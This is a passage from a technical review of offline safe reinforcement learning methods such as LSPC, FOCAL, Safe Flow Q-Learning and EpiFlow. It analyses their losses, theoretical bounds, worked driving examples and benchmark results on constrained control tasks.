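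The second loss has no cost term and covers all logged actions, including unsafe ones. An unsafe action with a high reward therefore still pulls μ toward the allowed code that best reproduces it, and safety depends on the fixed decoder and the limit ε. Koirala and colleagues acknowledge that the second encoder can exploit errors in the decoder's mapping and produce unsafe actions.

Restricting z can also make a collision more likely. In the earlier steering example, −1 and +1 are safe and anything between −0.5 and 0.5 causes a collision. A decoder that changes continuously with z has to pass through the unsafe angles to get from one safe side to the other. If z has one coordinate and the decoder outputs tanh(10z), the unsafe angles lie at |z| < 0.055. About 4% of unrestricted draws fall in that range, compared with 22% of draws restricted to ±0.25.

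The second encoder may not avoid the gap. If left and right earn equal reward and the decoder has a fixed variance, the best single code reproduces their average, which is straight ahead. One side's reward advantage must be about 0.55 higher than the other's to move the average beyond 0.5. Koirala and colleagues plot their policies' actions on CarRun and an easy driving task, but outline the safe actions with a convex hull, which would include an unsafe gap in the middle.

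### A joint exponent compared with a cut-off

Suppose the vehicle is in a feasible state with two equally common logged actions. Cutting a corner is rewarding but slightly unsafe, with A_r = 1, A_c = 0.3 and Q_h = 0.1. Braking gently has A_r = 0, A_c = 0 and Q_h = −0.6. The table uses a temperature of 3 for FISOR and the joint exponent, and LSPC's setting of 2 for both LSPC weights. The cost coefficients are illustrative.

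| Weight | Cutting the corner | Braking gently | Cutting the corner's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR's cut-off | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Joint exponent, ν = 2 | 3.32 | 1 | 77% |
| Joint exponent, ν = 5 | 0.22 | 1 | 18% |
| LSPC, cost weight for the decoder | 0.55 | 1 | 35% |
| LSPC, reward weight for the second encoder | 7.39 | 1 | 88% |

With a joint exponent, cutting the corner gets more weight than braking whenever its reward advantage exceeds 0.3ν. Raising ν from 2 to 5 shifts the preference in the table to braking, but if the reward advantage were 2 instead of 1, cutting the corner would again be preferred, with 82% of the weight. No finite ν rules out an unsafe action at every level of reward, whereas FISOR gives it zero weight however large the reward is.

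LSPC applies its two weights separately. The cost weight makes cutting the corner less common among the decoder's actions, and the reward weight then favors it. LSPC-O can cut the corner only if a code within ±ε produces that action. If the cut-off at 0.02 applies and cutting the corner has a cost value of 0.3, the decoder never trains on it, though it may still produce a similar action by interpolation.

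In related experiments, *LexiSafe* (2026) compares a *lexicographic* objective, which puts safety before reward, with a flat weighted sum of reward and cost.

With FISOR's cut-off, a small critic error near the boundary can turn an excluded action into the most likely one. The joint exponent changes smoothly, but a large ν also magnifies errors. At ν = 5, underestimating an action's A_c by 0.2 raises its share from 18% to 82%.

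The methods also differ in states where no action is safe. A joint exponent responds only to differences in cost between actions, since any cost they share cancels when the probabilities are normalized. If every action has the same expected cost, reward alone determines the policy, even when that cost is high. FISOR, by contrast, ignores reward in infeasible states.

### What LSPC's theory bounds

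Koirala and colleagues assume that the final policy π is close to the safe policy π_s that the CVAE represents, and that π_s is close to the optimal policy π*, with

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_s)\le\epsilon_1, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_s\|\pi^*)\le\epsilon_2 .$$

If C_m is the largest cost of a single step, the expected discounted cost then satisfies

$$V_c^{\pi} - l \;\le\; \frac{2C_m}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(\sqrt{\epsilon_1/2}+\sqrt{\epsilon_2/2}\Big).$$

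The reward lost relative to π* has the same bound, with the largest reward in place of C_m. The proof converts the divergences into a difference in action probabilities. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from adding up costs over time, and the other arises because small differences in actions lead to different states.

With γ = 0.99 and C_m = 1, the fraction equals 20,000. If both divergences are 0.01, the bound allows the cost to exceed the limit by about 2,800, but the largest possible discounted cost is 100. Guaranteeing an excess of at most 1 would require both divergences to be about one billionth. The bound also does not contain the range ε that the user sets, and Koirala and colleagues list the missing link between ε and cost as a limitation.

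They also claim that both errors shrink at least as fast as N^(−1/4) as the number of samples N grows. At that rate, halving the error takes 16 times as much data. The proof is unconvincing because it shows that a scaled error converges to a normal distribution and then treats the same quantity as converging to zero. It also assumes that training directly minimizes the divergence from the unknown optimal policy, but LSPC's losses do not do this.

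### Ablations

*FAWAC* varies the cost penalty and the temperature μ and reports the results in a figure. In the joint weight, a higher penalty shifts probability toward lower-cost actions. A lower μ concentrates probability on actions that already score well, including unsafe ones if the penalty is too low.

Koirala and colleagues also report their ablations of LSPC as curves:

- On an easy driving task with sparse traffic, they varied ε. A wider range raised LSPC-O's reward and also its cost, so different settings were safe under different cost limits.
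- On CarRun and BallCircle, they trained with λ at 1, 2 and 4. LSPC-S stayed within the limit at every setting and usually earned less at higher values. LSPC-O earned more with a low λ, but its cost rose and could exceed the limit.
- They replaced the expectile setting of 0.7 with 0.5, which makes the loss symmetric. LSPC-S earned more and stayed safe, while LSPC-O incurred higher costs.
- On the HalfCheetah running task, they swapped the two roles for 300,000 training steps, so that the CVAE learned reward and the second encoder reduced cost. With a small ε, the encoder could not learn to reduce cost effectively. A larger ε reduced cost somewhat but also lowered reward.

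The last test, though it covers only one task, supports learning safety first, because the allowed region then contains mostly safe actions before the search for reward begins. The tests of λ show that LSPC-O can be unsafe even when LSPC-S, which uses the same decoder, is safe.

The explanation for the expectile result is less clear. Koirala and colleagues say the asymmetric loss gives a conservative estimate of cost, but as printed it penalizes V_c more for lying above Q_c than below it. This pulls the estimate toward the lowest-cost logged actions, so it is lower than it would be under the symmetric loss.

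They also trained one controller on the easiest driving setting and another on the hardest, then tested them on the other settings without retraining, over 20 episodes each. Both stayed within all the cost limits. The controller trained on hard roads with dense traffic earned more reward on easier settings than on its own, while the one trained on the easiest setting earned less on harder ones.

Koirala and colleagues tested the policy every 20,000 steps during training. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) points out that these tests make it possible to select the best policy from a run but require a simulator, which is often unavailable in offline learning.

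### Which constraint the methods enforce

FAWAC enforces a soft constraint, despite the words "persistent safety" in its title. LSPC's stated problem is also soft, since it limits expected cumulative cost. The weight that Koirala and colleagues define for LSPC-O uses expected cost and does not test whether a state is feasible. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* nevertheless classes LSPC-O with FISOR as a hard-constraint method and describes its weight as a feasibility advantage.

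The cost limit l does not appear in any of LSPC's training losses either. The first stage favors low cost whatever the limit, and the user chooses ε to decide how much of that safety to give up for reward. A user who wants a particular limit therefore has to find a suitable ε by testing or accept a cautious default.

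## Critic gradients in place of weights: FOCAL and Safe Flow Q-Learning

FISOR, FAWAC and LSPC use critics to decide how strongly to imitate each logged action. FOCAL (Feasibility-Optimized Conditional Actor Learning) and Safe Flow Q-Learning, both from 2026, instead use a critic's gradient, which is how the estimated value changes with the action, to adjust the policy so that its own actions score better. Keswani and colleagues, who developed FOCAL, object to exponential weights because errors in the critics enter the exponent.

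### How an exponential weight amplifies errors

If the critics overestimate an action's reward advantage by δ, its weight, e^(αA_r), is too large by a factor of e^(αδ). With FISOR's α = 3 (a temperature of 1/3), an overestimate of 0.5 multiplies the weight by about 4.5, and an underestimate of 0.5 divides it by 4.5. These errors don't cancel, because the average of 4.5 and 0.22 is about 2.4 rather than 1.

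For errors that follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation σ, Keswani and colleagues derive the bias and variance of the resulting policy update. Measured relative to the error-free update, they are

$$\text{bias} = \Big|e^{\alpha m + \alpha^2\sigma^2/2} - 1\Big|, \qquad \text{variance} = e^{2\alpha m + \alpha^2\sigma^2}\big(e^{\alpha^2\sigma^2} - 1\big).$$

If α = 3 and the errors average zero, then with σ = 0.2 the expected update is about 20% too large, and the update's standard deviation is 79% of the correct update. With σ = 0.5, the expected update is 208% too large, and the standard deviation is nine times the correct update.

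The bias does little harm if the errors have the same spread for every action, because all the weights then grow by the same factor on average. This acts like a higher learning rate and leaves the preferences between actions unchanged. When the spread differs between actions, exponential weights tend to favor the actions with the least certain critic estimates. For example, if two actions are equally good but σ is 0.2 for one and 0.5 for the other, the second gets 2.6 times as much weight per example on average.

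The formulas assume unclipped weights, but FISOR caps them at 100 in feasible states. Keswani and colleagues note that a cap bounds the variance but adds its own bias. For an action with a true advantage of zero and σ = 0.5, the cap makes little difference, lowering the bias from 208% to about 201% and the standard deviation from nine to seven times the correct update. The cap affects high-advantage actions more because their weights reach it more often.

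### The same errors in a gradient

A gradient update depends on differences between the critic's values at nearby actions. If the critic is too high by the same amount for every action, the gradient stays correct. Keswani and colleagues prove that

$$\|\text{bias}\| \le \lambda\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}F}\,\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}_{\hat a}[m(\hat a)]}, \qquad \text{variance} \le \lambda^2\,\operatorname{tr}F\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat a}[\sigma^2(\hat a)],$$

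where â is an action from the policy, λ is the strength of the critic term, and tr F measures how sensitively the distribution of actions responds to changes in the network's parameters. Here m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the critic's error at each action. When σ rises from 0.2 to 0.5, this bound on the variance grows about sixfold, while the variance under unclipped exponential weights grows about 130-fold.

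The comparison favors gradients as errors grow, but it does not show that they are more accurate at any particular error level, because the results for weights are exact, while those for gradients are upper bounds that contain tr F, which could be large. The bounds also assume that the policy adds Gaussian noise to each action, while FOCAL's training loss evaluates the critic at the noiseless action. Without that noise to smooth the critic, a tiny error can have a steep slope. For example, an error of 0.01·sin(1000a) never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10.

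Using critic gradients also removes some of the protection that implicit Q-learning provides. Weighted imitation evaluates the critics only on logged actions, while a gradient update also evaluates them on actions generated by the policy. FOCAL limits this risk by keeping the generated actions close to logged ones.

### FOCAL's training step

FOCAL learns its critics much as FISOR does, with the same two-level violation signal of −1 and 25. It trains only the critics for the first 100,000 steps, then trains the actor as well for the remaining 900,000. The actor is a conditional variational autoencoder, like LSPC's, that reconstructs each logged action a as â.

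In each training step, FOCAL first sorts the logged transitions by the signs of V_h and Q_h. The table compares its treatment with FISOR's.

| Estimated state | Logged action | FISOR | FOCAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible (V_h ≤ 0) | Q_h ≤ 0 | Weight by reward advantage | Reconstruct and increase Q_r |
| Feasible (V_h ≤ 0) | Q_h > 0 | Zero weight | Skip |
| Infeasible (V_h > 0) | Q_h > 0 | Weight by safety advantage | Reconstruct and reduce Q_h |
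| Infeasible (V_h > 0) | Q_h ≤ 0 | Weight by safety advantage | Skip |

For the transitions it keeps, FOCAL minimizes

$$\|a-\hat a\|^2 - \lambda_r Q_r(s,\hat a) \ \text{ in feasible states}, \qquad \|a-\hat a\|^2 + \lambda_h Q_h(s,\hat a) \ \text{ in infeasible states},$$

plus the usual penalty that keeps the codes near a standard normal distribution. The first term is the reconstruction error. The strengths λ_r and λ_h are 2.5 divided by the average absolute value of the corresponding critic over the batch, so changing the units of reward does not change the balance. This combination of imitation and critic gradient comes from TD3+BC, an earlier offline method that considers reward alone.

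FOCAL never combines the two critics' gradients on a single transition, so it doesn't need a coefficient that trades reward against safety at each state. However, the actor uses one network for all states, and each update sums gradients over the whole batch, so reward gradients from feasible states can still affect the actor's behavior in infeasible ones.

### Safe actions that FOCAL skips

Keswani and colleagues skip transitions with V_h > 0 and Q_h ≤ 0. The exact values could never have these signs together, because a state with a safe action is feasible. But FOCAL fits V_h with the same expectile setting as FISOR, so the fitted V_h can be positive even when most of the logged actions are safe.

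In the earlier steering example, a third of the drivers went left, a third went right and a third went straight. If going straight causes a violation at the next step, its Q_h is about 24.7, while Q_h is −1 for the other two actions. At the expectile setting of 0.9, V_h is about +0.4, so the state counts as infeasible. FOCAL then skips the left and right turns and trains only on going straight. The safety gradient may not correct this. Every steering angle that hits the hazard at the next step has the same Q_h, so the gradient is zero except near the edges of the unsafe range. FISOR also treats the state as infeasible, but it gives the two safe turns the maximum weight.

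Keswani and colleagues tested the rule on AntVelocity, a task with a speed limit. Transitions of this kind made up less than 5% of each batch, and training with or without them gave similar return and cost. This suggests the problem is rare on this task. They did not report the share for tasks with hazards to avoid, where logs are more likely to contain both safe and unsafe actions in similar states.

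### Why feasible states get no safety gradient

In feasible states, FOCAL trains only on logged actions that the critic already classifies as safe. Keswani and colleagues omit the safety gradient there because lowering Q_h further could push the actor deeper into the feasible region and reduce its reward. They rely on the reconstruction term to keep the new action safe, and their Proposition 1 bounds how far that action can drift.

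Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the action that training aims for:

$$\hat a^* = a + \frac{\lambda_r}{2}\nabla Q_r(s,\hat a^*).$$

If the slope of Q_r never exceeds L_r and that of Q_h never exceeds L_h, then

$$\|\hat a^* - a\| \le \frac{\lambda_r L_r}{2}, \qquad Q_h(s,\hat a^*) \le Q_h(s,a) + \frac{\lambda_r L_r L_h}{2}.$$

Suppose the logged acceleration is 0.2, Q_r rises by 4 per unit of acceleration, and the average size of Q_r in the batch is 50. Then λ_r is 0.05 and the target acceleration is 0.3. If Q_h is −0.6 at the logged action and rises by 20 per unit, it reaches +1.4 at the target. The training target would then be an action that is unsafe according to the critic, and the proposition does not rule this out.

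A slope of 20 is plausible because the two-level signal makes Q_h jump from about −1 to nearly 25 between an action that just avoids a violation and one that just causes it. The bound is therefore weakest near the boundary. It also applies only to the learned critic and the training target, not to the critic's errors or the actions the decoder produces from random codes after training.

### Narrower sampling near the boundary

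When the controller runs, FOCAL draws 16 codes, decodes them into candidate actions and lets the critics choose among them. It sets the spread of the codes according to the state's safety value:

$$\sigma_z(s) = \text{clip}\big(-V_h(s),\ 0.1,\ 1\big).$$

Here *clip* keeps the result between 0.1 and 1. A state with V_h = −1, from which the critic predicts no violation, gets a spread of 1. At V_h = −0.4 the spread is 0.4. It is 0.1 for any V_h above −0.1, which includes every infeasible state. The idea is that codes near zero produce typical actions, which are preferable when there is little room for error.

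FOCAL then clips every coordinate of the code to between −0.5 and 0.5. At a spread of 1, about 62% of the coordinates hit that limit, so the actual standard deviation is 0.43. Halving the spread to 0.5 only reduces the standard deviation to 0.36, so most of the narrowing happens at lower settings, close to the boundary.

On the Hopper running task, half the visited states had a spread strictly between the two extremes, and 39% had the minimum. On DroneRun the shares were 39% and 22%. Keswani and colleagues compared the adaptive spread with fixed ones on four tasks:

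| Spread | CarGoal1: return, cost | DroneRun: return, cost | AntVelocity: return, cost | CarRun: return, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.61, 0.80 | 0.58, 0.58 | 0.81, 0.00 | 0.83, 0.00 |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 0.59, 1.43 | 0.58, 1.33 | 0.74, 0.00 | 0.75, 0.00 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.62, 1.36 | 0.56, 1.26 | 0.77, 0.00 | 0.82, 0.00 |
| Fixed at 1.0 | 0.62, 1.63 | 0.56, 0.80 | 0.76, 0.00 | 0.82, 0.00 |

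Only the adaptive version stayed within the cost limit on all four tasks. Narrow sampling does not seem to be safer in itself, since the cost on DroneRun rose from 0.80 to 1.33 as the fixed spread shrank. With a narrow spread, the 16 candidates are similar, so the critics have less to choose from. The DroneRun result is uncertain because FOCAL's cost there varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.38, which is larger than the gap between the adaptive version and the one with the widest fixed spread.

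### Evidence for gradients over weights

To test the central claim, Keswani and colleagues replaced FOCAL's gradient terms with exponential weights, capped as in FISOR, and left the critics, sorting rule and sampling unchanged. They ran both versions three times on AntVelocity and DroneCircle. The weighted version's cost fluctuated more and exceeded the limit at several points during training, while the gradient version's cost stayed below the limit.

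This fits the argument about error amplification, but it covers only two tasks and does not vary the size of the critic errors. In the same paper's benchmark comparison, FISOR used the same weight caps and recorded zero cost on both tasks. Capped weights therefore do not cause violations on these tasks in every design, and the instability may depend on how the weights interact with FOCAL's autoencoder or sorting rule.

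FOCAL also stayed within the cost limit on four tasks when trained on a quarter of the trajectories, with a highest normalized cost of 0.53. In a harder test, Keswani and colleagues kept only the 20% of trajectories with the lowest cost, which removes many of the examples from which the safety critic learns the boundary. FOCAL had no violations on the three running tasks they tried, but its return fell from 0.83 to 0.27 on Hopper and from 0.81 to 0.46 on AntVelocity, while barely changing on HalfCheetah. The remaining trajectories still contained some violations, so the test does not show how FOCAL would perform without any.

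FOCAL's clearest advantage over FISOR is speed. On the Walker2d running task, 1,000 steps took about 18 seconds with FISOR and 1.43 seconds with FOCAL, including simulation time. Two older methods that act in a single pass took less than a second but exceeded the cost limit.

### Flow matching and one-step distillation

In *Safe Flow Q-Learning*, Tayal, Tayal and Prakash (2026) also replace weights with critic gradients. They argue that weighted regression often extracts a poor policy from good critics, so methods that use it have to select among many samples at run time. Their controller produces one action and executes it.

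It learns to imitate the log by *flow matching*, which trains a network to move random noise to a logged action along a straight line. For a logged action a, a random vector z and a time t between 0 and 1, training forms the intermediate point

$$x_t = (1-t)\,z + t\,a$$

and minimizes the squared difference between the network's output v(x_t, s, t) and the velocity a − z. If z is −0.4 and a is 1, the velocity is 1.4 and the point at t = 0.25 is −0.05. To generate an action, the sampler starts from a fresh z at t = 0 and follows the predicted velocity to t = 1 in small steps. Tayal and colleagues use ten. After the initial draw nothing is random, so in a given state the same z always leads to the same action.

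Improving such a policy with a critic would require sending the critic's gradient back through all ten steps. *Q-Flow* describes this as a frequent source of instability, and criticizes the usual remedies for limiting how complex a policy can be. The remedy that Tayal and colleagues adopt comes from *Flow Q-learning* (2025), a method for reward alone. It trains a second network, the *one-step actor*, to turn the state and z directly into an action. This actor minimizes

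$$-Q_r(s,\hat a) + \lambda\,\|\hat a - a_{\text{flow}}(s,z)\|^2,$$

where â is its own action and a_flow is the action that the flow model produces from the same z. The second term is *distillation*, in which a fast network learns to copy the output of a slow one. Because each z has a single target, the squared error does not force the actor to average left and right turns. The critic's gradient now passes through only one network, and the flow model is no longer needed once training ends.

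Tayal and colleagues describe their distillation target as the result of a single integration step, which would undo this benefit. At t = 0 the intermediate point is pure noise and contains no information about the logged action, so the best prediction of the velocity is the average logged action minus z. One full step from any z therefore ends at the average action, which in the steering example is straight ahead, into the hazard. The description may be a mistake, since *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* specifies several steps for the target in the original method, and Tayal and colleagues built on that method's published code.

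### Safe Flow Q-Learning's critics

The reward critics use implicit Q-learning. The original Flow Q-learning instead feeds the actor's next action into the critic's training target, so errors at unfamiliar actions can spread through the value estimates.

The safety critic learns from the target

$$\max\{h(s),\ \gamma V_h(s')\}.$$

Unlike the rule in FISOR and FOCAL, this one omits the term (1 − γ)h(s), which helps it detect distant violations. If a violation of size 25 is unavoidable in k steps, the value is 25γ^k, which is positive for any k. FISOR's rule fails to detect unavoidable violations more than 324 steps away.

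But the printed rule also erases the margin in safe states. If a vehicle stays at h = −1 forever and its value starts at −1, the first update gives −0.99, the next −0.98, and the value eventually reaches zero. The same happens in every state from which the controller can stay safe, so these values end up exactly on the threshold, as cost values do. Training pushes the actor toward reward only where Q_h is strictly below zero, which would never happen with an exact critic. The published controllers do earn reward, so either the code uses a different rule or the trained critics are far enough from the exact solution to give negative values.

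The paper is also inconsistent about how it combines the estimates from its two copies of the safety critic. The main text uses the larger estimate, which is the cautious choice, but the appendix uses the smaller one for both reward and safety.

The violation signal is more informative than FISOR's, which has only two levels. On tasks with a speed limit, h is the current speed minus the limit, so the critic can distinguish a runner just below the limit from one standing still.

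### A gate between reward and safety

The actor's loss adds a safety condition to the one from Flow Q-learning. For each state and z, Tayal and colleagues compute the actor's action â and minimize

$$\lambda\,\|\hat a - a_{\text{flow}}\|^2 + \begin{cases} -Q_r(s,\hat a) & \text{if } Q_h(s,\hat a) < 0,\\[3pt] \max\{0,\,Q_h(s,\hat a)\} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

FOCAL sorts transitions by the logged action, while the gate in Safe Flow Q-Learning tests the action that the actor currently proposes. If that action is unsafe in a feasible state, the safety gradient pushes it back toward safety. FOCAL has no such correction during training. However, the flow model in Safe Flow Q-Learning imitates the whole log, so the distillation term also pulls the actor toward unsafe logged behavior.

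Tayal and colleagues reject the weighted sum −Q_r + η·max(0, Q_h) in favor of a gate. Suppose Q_r rises by 4 per unit of steering toward a hazard and Q_h rises by 1. Just past the boundary, if η is below 4, the reward gradient outweighs the safety gradient in the weighted sum, and the actor keeps moving toward the hazard. With the gate, reward has no influence there, so the actor always moves back.

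The relative sizes of the gradients still matter at the boundary. In the same example, ignoring distillation, an update inside the safe region moves the action outward four times as far as an update outside moves it back. The actor would therefore spend about four training steps just outside the boundary for each one inside. A small learning rate keeps the action very close to the boundary, but even a slight overshoot is unsafe, and the controller executes its single action without a later check. Tayal and colleagues acknowledge that the abrupt switch could affect training and suggest a smoother gate. Their March preprint also calibrates the safety threshold after training, but the abstract of their August conference version no longer mentions this step.

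### Tests of Safe Flow Q-Learning

Tayal and colleagues do not compare the gate with a weighted sum, so the gate's contribution is unknown. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) report near-zero violations on benchmark tasks with Safe Diffusion Q-learning, which adds a direct cost penalty to a diffusion policy's objective. This suggests that a penalty can also work, although the two methods differ in too many other ways to compare directly. In online learning, *Safe Score Matching* (2026) combines diffusion policies with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

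Safe Flow Q-Learning mainly tests its one-step actor on a boat that has to pass two round obstacles in a river. The current's speed reaches two units and the boat's only one, so in midstream the boat can't stop or turn back and has to start steering around an obstacle well before reaching it. The training data contains a million steps of random steering. Safe Flow Q-Learning generated one action per step and had no collisions from 500 random starting points. FISOR and SafeIFQL, a safe flow-matching version of implicit Q-learning, needed 16 candidate actions per step to reach comparable safety.

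The test supports the claim that critic gradients can replace selection among samples, at least on a problem with two coordinates and logged data that cover the whole river. It does not separate the effects of the gradients and distillation, because neither competing method uses critic gradients or distillation.

Safe Flow Q-Learning took 0.14 seconds per episode, compared with 0.33 for FISOR with 16 candidates and 0.24 for FISOR with one. It took 128 seconds to train, compared with 113 for FISOR and 64 for SafeIFQL. The speedup over FISOR is much smaller than FOCAL's on Walker2d, but the two papers used different hardware and software, so the ratios don't show which of the newer methods is faster.

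## One value function for safety and reward: EpiFlow

FISOR, FOCAL and Safe Flow Q-Learning learn separately how rewarding and how safe an action is. Their reward critics score each action as if the controller could do anything afterward, including actions the safety critic would rate as unsafe, so they can rank two safe actions in the wrong order. *EpiFlow* (Tayal, Tayal and Prakash, 2026) instead trains the controller on a single value function that measures whether a given amount of reward is reachable without ever breaking the safety limit.

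### A reward that only an unsafe step can reach

Suppose the vehicle is at a fork, and both turns are safe. The left road ends in front of a hazard with a reward of 10 behind it. The vehicle can drive through the hazard to collect the 10, or stop and get nothing. The right road leads safely to a reward of 5. A controller that must stay safe should turn right.

The reward critic assigns turning left a value of 10, because its training doesn't exclude driving through the hazard, and turning right a value of 5. Ignoring discounting, the reward advantages are 0 and −5, so with FISOR's temperature of α₁ = 3, turning left gets about three million times as much weight as turning right. Once the vehicle is in front of the hazard, FISOR excludes driving on because that action's Q_h is positive. The vehicle stops there and earns 0, whereas turning right would have earned 5.

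With a real log, whether the mistake occurs depends on how often earlier drivers took the unsafe step. At an expectile of 0.9, the reward critic assigns the left turn a higher value when more than 10% of the logged actions in front of the hazard go through it.

Lemma 1 of Zheng and colleagues seems to rule this out, since it states that maximizing A_r in each state maximizes the return. The proof uses the identity

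$$J(\pi) = J(\pi_r^*) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A_r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where J is the expected return and π_r* is the best policy when safety does not matter. At the fork, J(π_r*) is 10. A policy that turns right has an advantage of −5 at the fork and loses nothing later, so its return is 5. A policy that turns left loses nothing at the fork, but stopping in front of the hazard has an advantage of −10, so its return is 0.

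The failing step is the claim that a policy with the highest A_r in every state also has the highest total over the states it visits. This is true without a safety limit, because every state then has an action with an A_r of zero and none higher, so the best total is zero whichever states the policy visits. Once the limit rules out some actions, the best remaining A_r is 0 at the fork but −10 in front of the hazard. The total now depends on which states the policy visits, and choosing the best action in each state separately doesn't take that into account.

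This counterexample follows from FISOR's definitions. Tayal and colleagues make only the general objection that methods switching between separately learned safety and performance values often sacrifice performance.

### Adding a reward target to the state

EpiFlow adds a number z to the state, a target for the discounted return. Its value function is

$$\hat V(s,z) = \min_\pi \max\Big\{\,z - \sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t r_t,\ \ \max_{t\ge0}\gamma^t h(s_t)\Big\}, \qquad s_0 = s .$$

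The first term is the shortfall, the amount by which the return misses the target. The second is the worst violation signal, discounted by how far away it is. Discounting changes the size of h but not its sign. V̂(s, z) is therefore zero or negative only if some policy reaches the target and stays safe forever. (Tayal and colleagues use the opposite sign, so that positive means success.) The largest target that passes,

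$$z^*(s) = \max\{z : \hat V(s,z)\le 0\},$$

is the highest return that a safe controller can earn from s.

At the fork, let h be −1 in safe states and +1 in the hazard, again without discounting. Each of the three possible routes then has the following score, the larger of its shortfall and its violation:

| Target z | Left, then through the hazard | Left, then stop | Right | V̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
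| 4 | 1 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 1 |

The largest target with V̂ ≤ 0 is 5, and turning right has the lowest score at that target. The reward of 10 no longer makes the left turn attractive, because the only route to that reward has a violation of +1.

Control theorists call this an *epigraph* formulation, after the term for the region on one side of a function's graph. The boundary z = z*(s) separates the targets a safe controller can reach from those it cannot. Tayal and colleagues take the idea from a 2013 optimal control paper by Altarovici, Bokanowski and Zidani, and note that So and Fan derived a similar recursion for online learning in 2023.

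### Why the recursion can lose the reward

If transitions are deterministic, V̂ obeys a one-step relation:

$$\hat V(s,z) = \max\Big\{h(s),\ \gamma \min_a \hat V(s',z')\Big\}, \qquad z' = \frac{z-r}{\gamma}.$$

Each update of z subtracts the reward just earned and divides the remainder by γ, so that the new target is discounted from the next step. For example, if γ = 0.99, a target of 10 and a reward of 1 give a new target of 9/0.99, or about 9.09.

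Reward enters this relation only through the change from z to z'. If V̂ ignores z, that change has no effect, and the relation reduces to the recursion for the safety value alone. The safety value, which is the same for every z, is therefore an exact solution. In Tayal and colleagues' contour plots for the boat, a network trained on this relation alone gives nearly the same contours at every z. They attribute this failure to limited data, but unlimited data would not rule out the solution either.

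To prevent this, they add a bound. No policy can do better on return and safety together than the best policy for each does separately, so

$$\hat V(s,z) \ \ge\ \max\{z - V_r(s),\ V_h(s)\},$$

where V_h also uses discounted violations. (With their sign, this is an upper bound.) EpiFlow learns V_r and V_h with ordinary implicit Q-learning and penalizes V̂ for falling below the bound:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big\{0,\ \max\{z - V_r(s),\,V_h(s)\} - \hat V(s,z)\big\}\Big].$$

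The bound reintroduces the reward critic that ignores safety. At the fork V_r is 10, so the bound alone would allow any target up to 10, and the recursion has to correct this. Each step of lookahead replaces part of the predicted reward with reward that the vehicle actually collects, and after k steps at most a fraction γ^k of the original error remains. Enforcing both conditions everywhere therefore gives the right value in exact arithmetic. EpiFlow enforces the bound only through a penalty, so the balance between the bound and the recursion depends on the penalty's strength λ.

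### Training the value function and the actor

For each logged transition, EpiFlow draws a random z from a fixed range and computes z'. It fits an action value Q̂(s, z, a) to the target max{h(s), γV̂(s', z')} by squared error. Then it fits V̂(s, z) to Q̂ with the expectile loss at τ = 0.9, weighted toward the logged actions with the lowest values, and adds λ times the penalty. One transition can train the network at many values of z, but the network has to learn a function with z as an extra input.

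To train the controller, EpiFlow needs z*(s) for each state in the batch. V̂ never falls as the target z rises, so a *binary search* can find the largest z with V̂ ≤ 0. It tests the middle of the range, keeps the upper half if V̂ ≤ 0 there and the lower half otherwise, and repeats. Ten tests narrow a range of 1,000 to about 1. If V̂ is above 0 for every target in the range, EpiFlow uses the lowest one. The shortfall is then usually negative, so the violation determines V̂, and the actor learns to reduce the violation.

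The policy is a one-step actor distilled from a flow-matching model of the log, as in Safe Flow Q-Learning. Its loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\hat Q\big(s,\,z^*(s),\,\hat a\big) + \alpha\,\|\hat a - a_{\text{flow}}(s,\eta)\|^2\Big],$$

where â is the actor's action, a_flow is the flow model's action from the same random vector η, and α is 0.1. The loss needs no gate between reward and safety. If the violation is the larger term in Q̂, the gradient reduces the violation, and if the shortfall is larger, the gradient raises the return. The finished actor takes only the state and η as inputs, so the search for z* adds nothing to the time it needs to act.

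### Two weak points in the definition

V̂ measures return and violation on the same scale, so an unsafe action can score best when the search overestimates z*. In the last row of the fork example, where the target is 10, driving through the hazard has the lowest score because turning right misses the target by 5, which counts for more than a violation of 1. An actor trained at that target would learn to drive into the hazard. Turning right is best only while z is below 6, which is 1 above the true z*. If h were +25 in the hazard, as with FISOR's signal, turning right would stay best up to a target of 30.

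For the SafetyGymnasium tasks, however, Tayal and colleagues set h to −25 in safe states and +1 in unsafe ones, which reverses the magnitudes FISOR uses. On a task with a reward of 3 per step, the discounted return is about 300, so an error of a third of a percent in z* could make a violation look better than missing the target. EpiFlow's low measured costs suggest that such errors do little harm in practice, or that the code scales the quantities differently. Tayal and colleagues attribute the few remaining violations, on Hopper and two of the car tasks, to a slightly optimistic z* where the log has little data near the boundary, which is consistent with this kind of error.

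The discount on h also erases the safety margin, as it does in Safe Flow Q-Learning. Over an infinite horizon, the exact V̂ is zero for every target a safe controller can reach and positive for the rest, so the binary search must distinguish zero from slightly positive values. A constant error of +0.004 would make every target fail. Tayal and colleagues report that the search was stable on all tasks and training runs, but not how accurate the resulting z* was.

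### FISOR-FM: the same policy with a separate safety value

EpiFlow differs from FISOR in both its value function and its policy, so a direct comparison can't show which difference helps. Tayal and colleagues therefore built FISOR-FM, which keeps EpiFlow's flow-matching policy but uses FISOR's safety value. FISOR-FM resembles Safe Flow Q-Learning, also by Tayal and colleagues. Each score is an average over 500 episodes and five training runs, with a cost limit of 10.

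| Task | Return: EpiFlow | Return: FISOR-FM | Return: FISOR | Cost: EpiFlow | Cost: FISOR-FM | Cost: FISOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hopper | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
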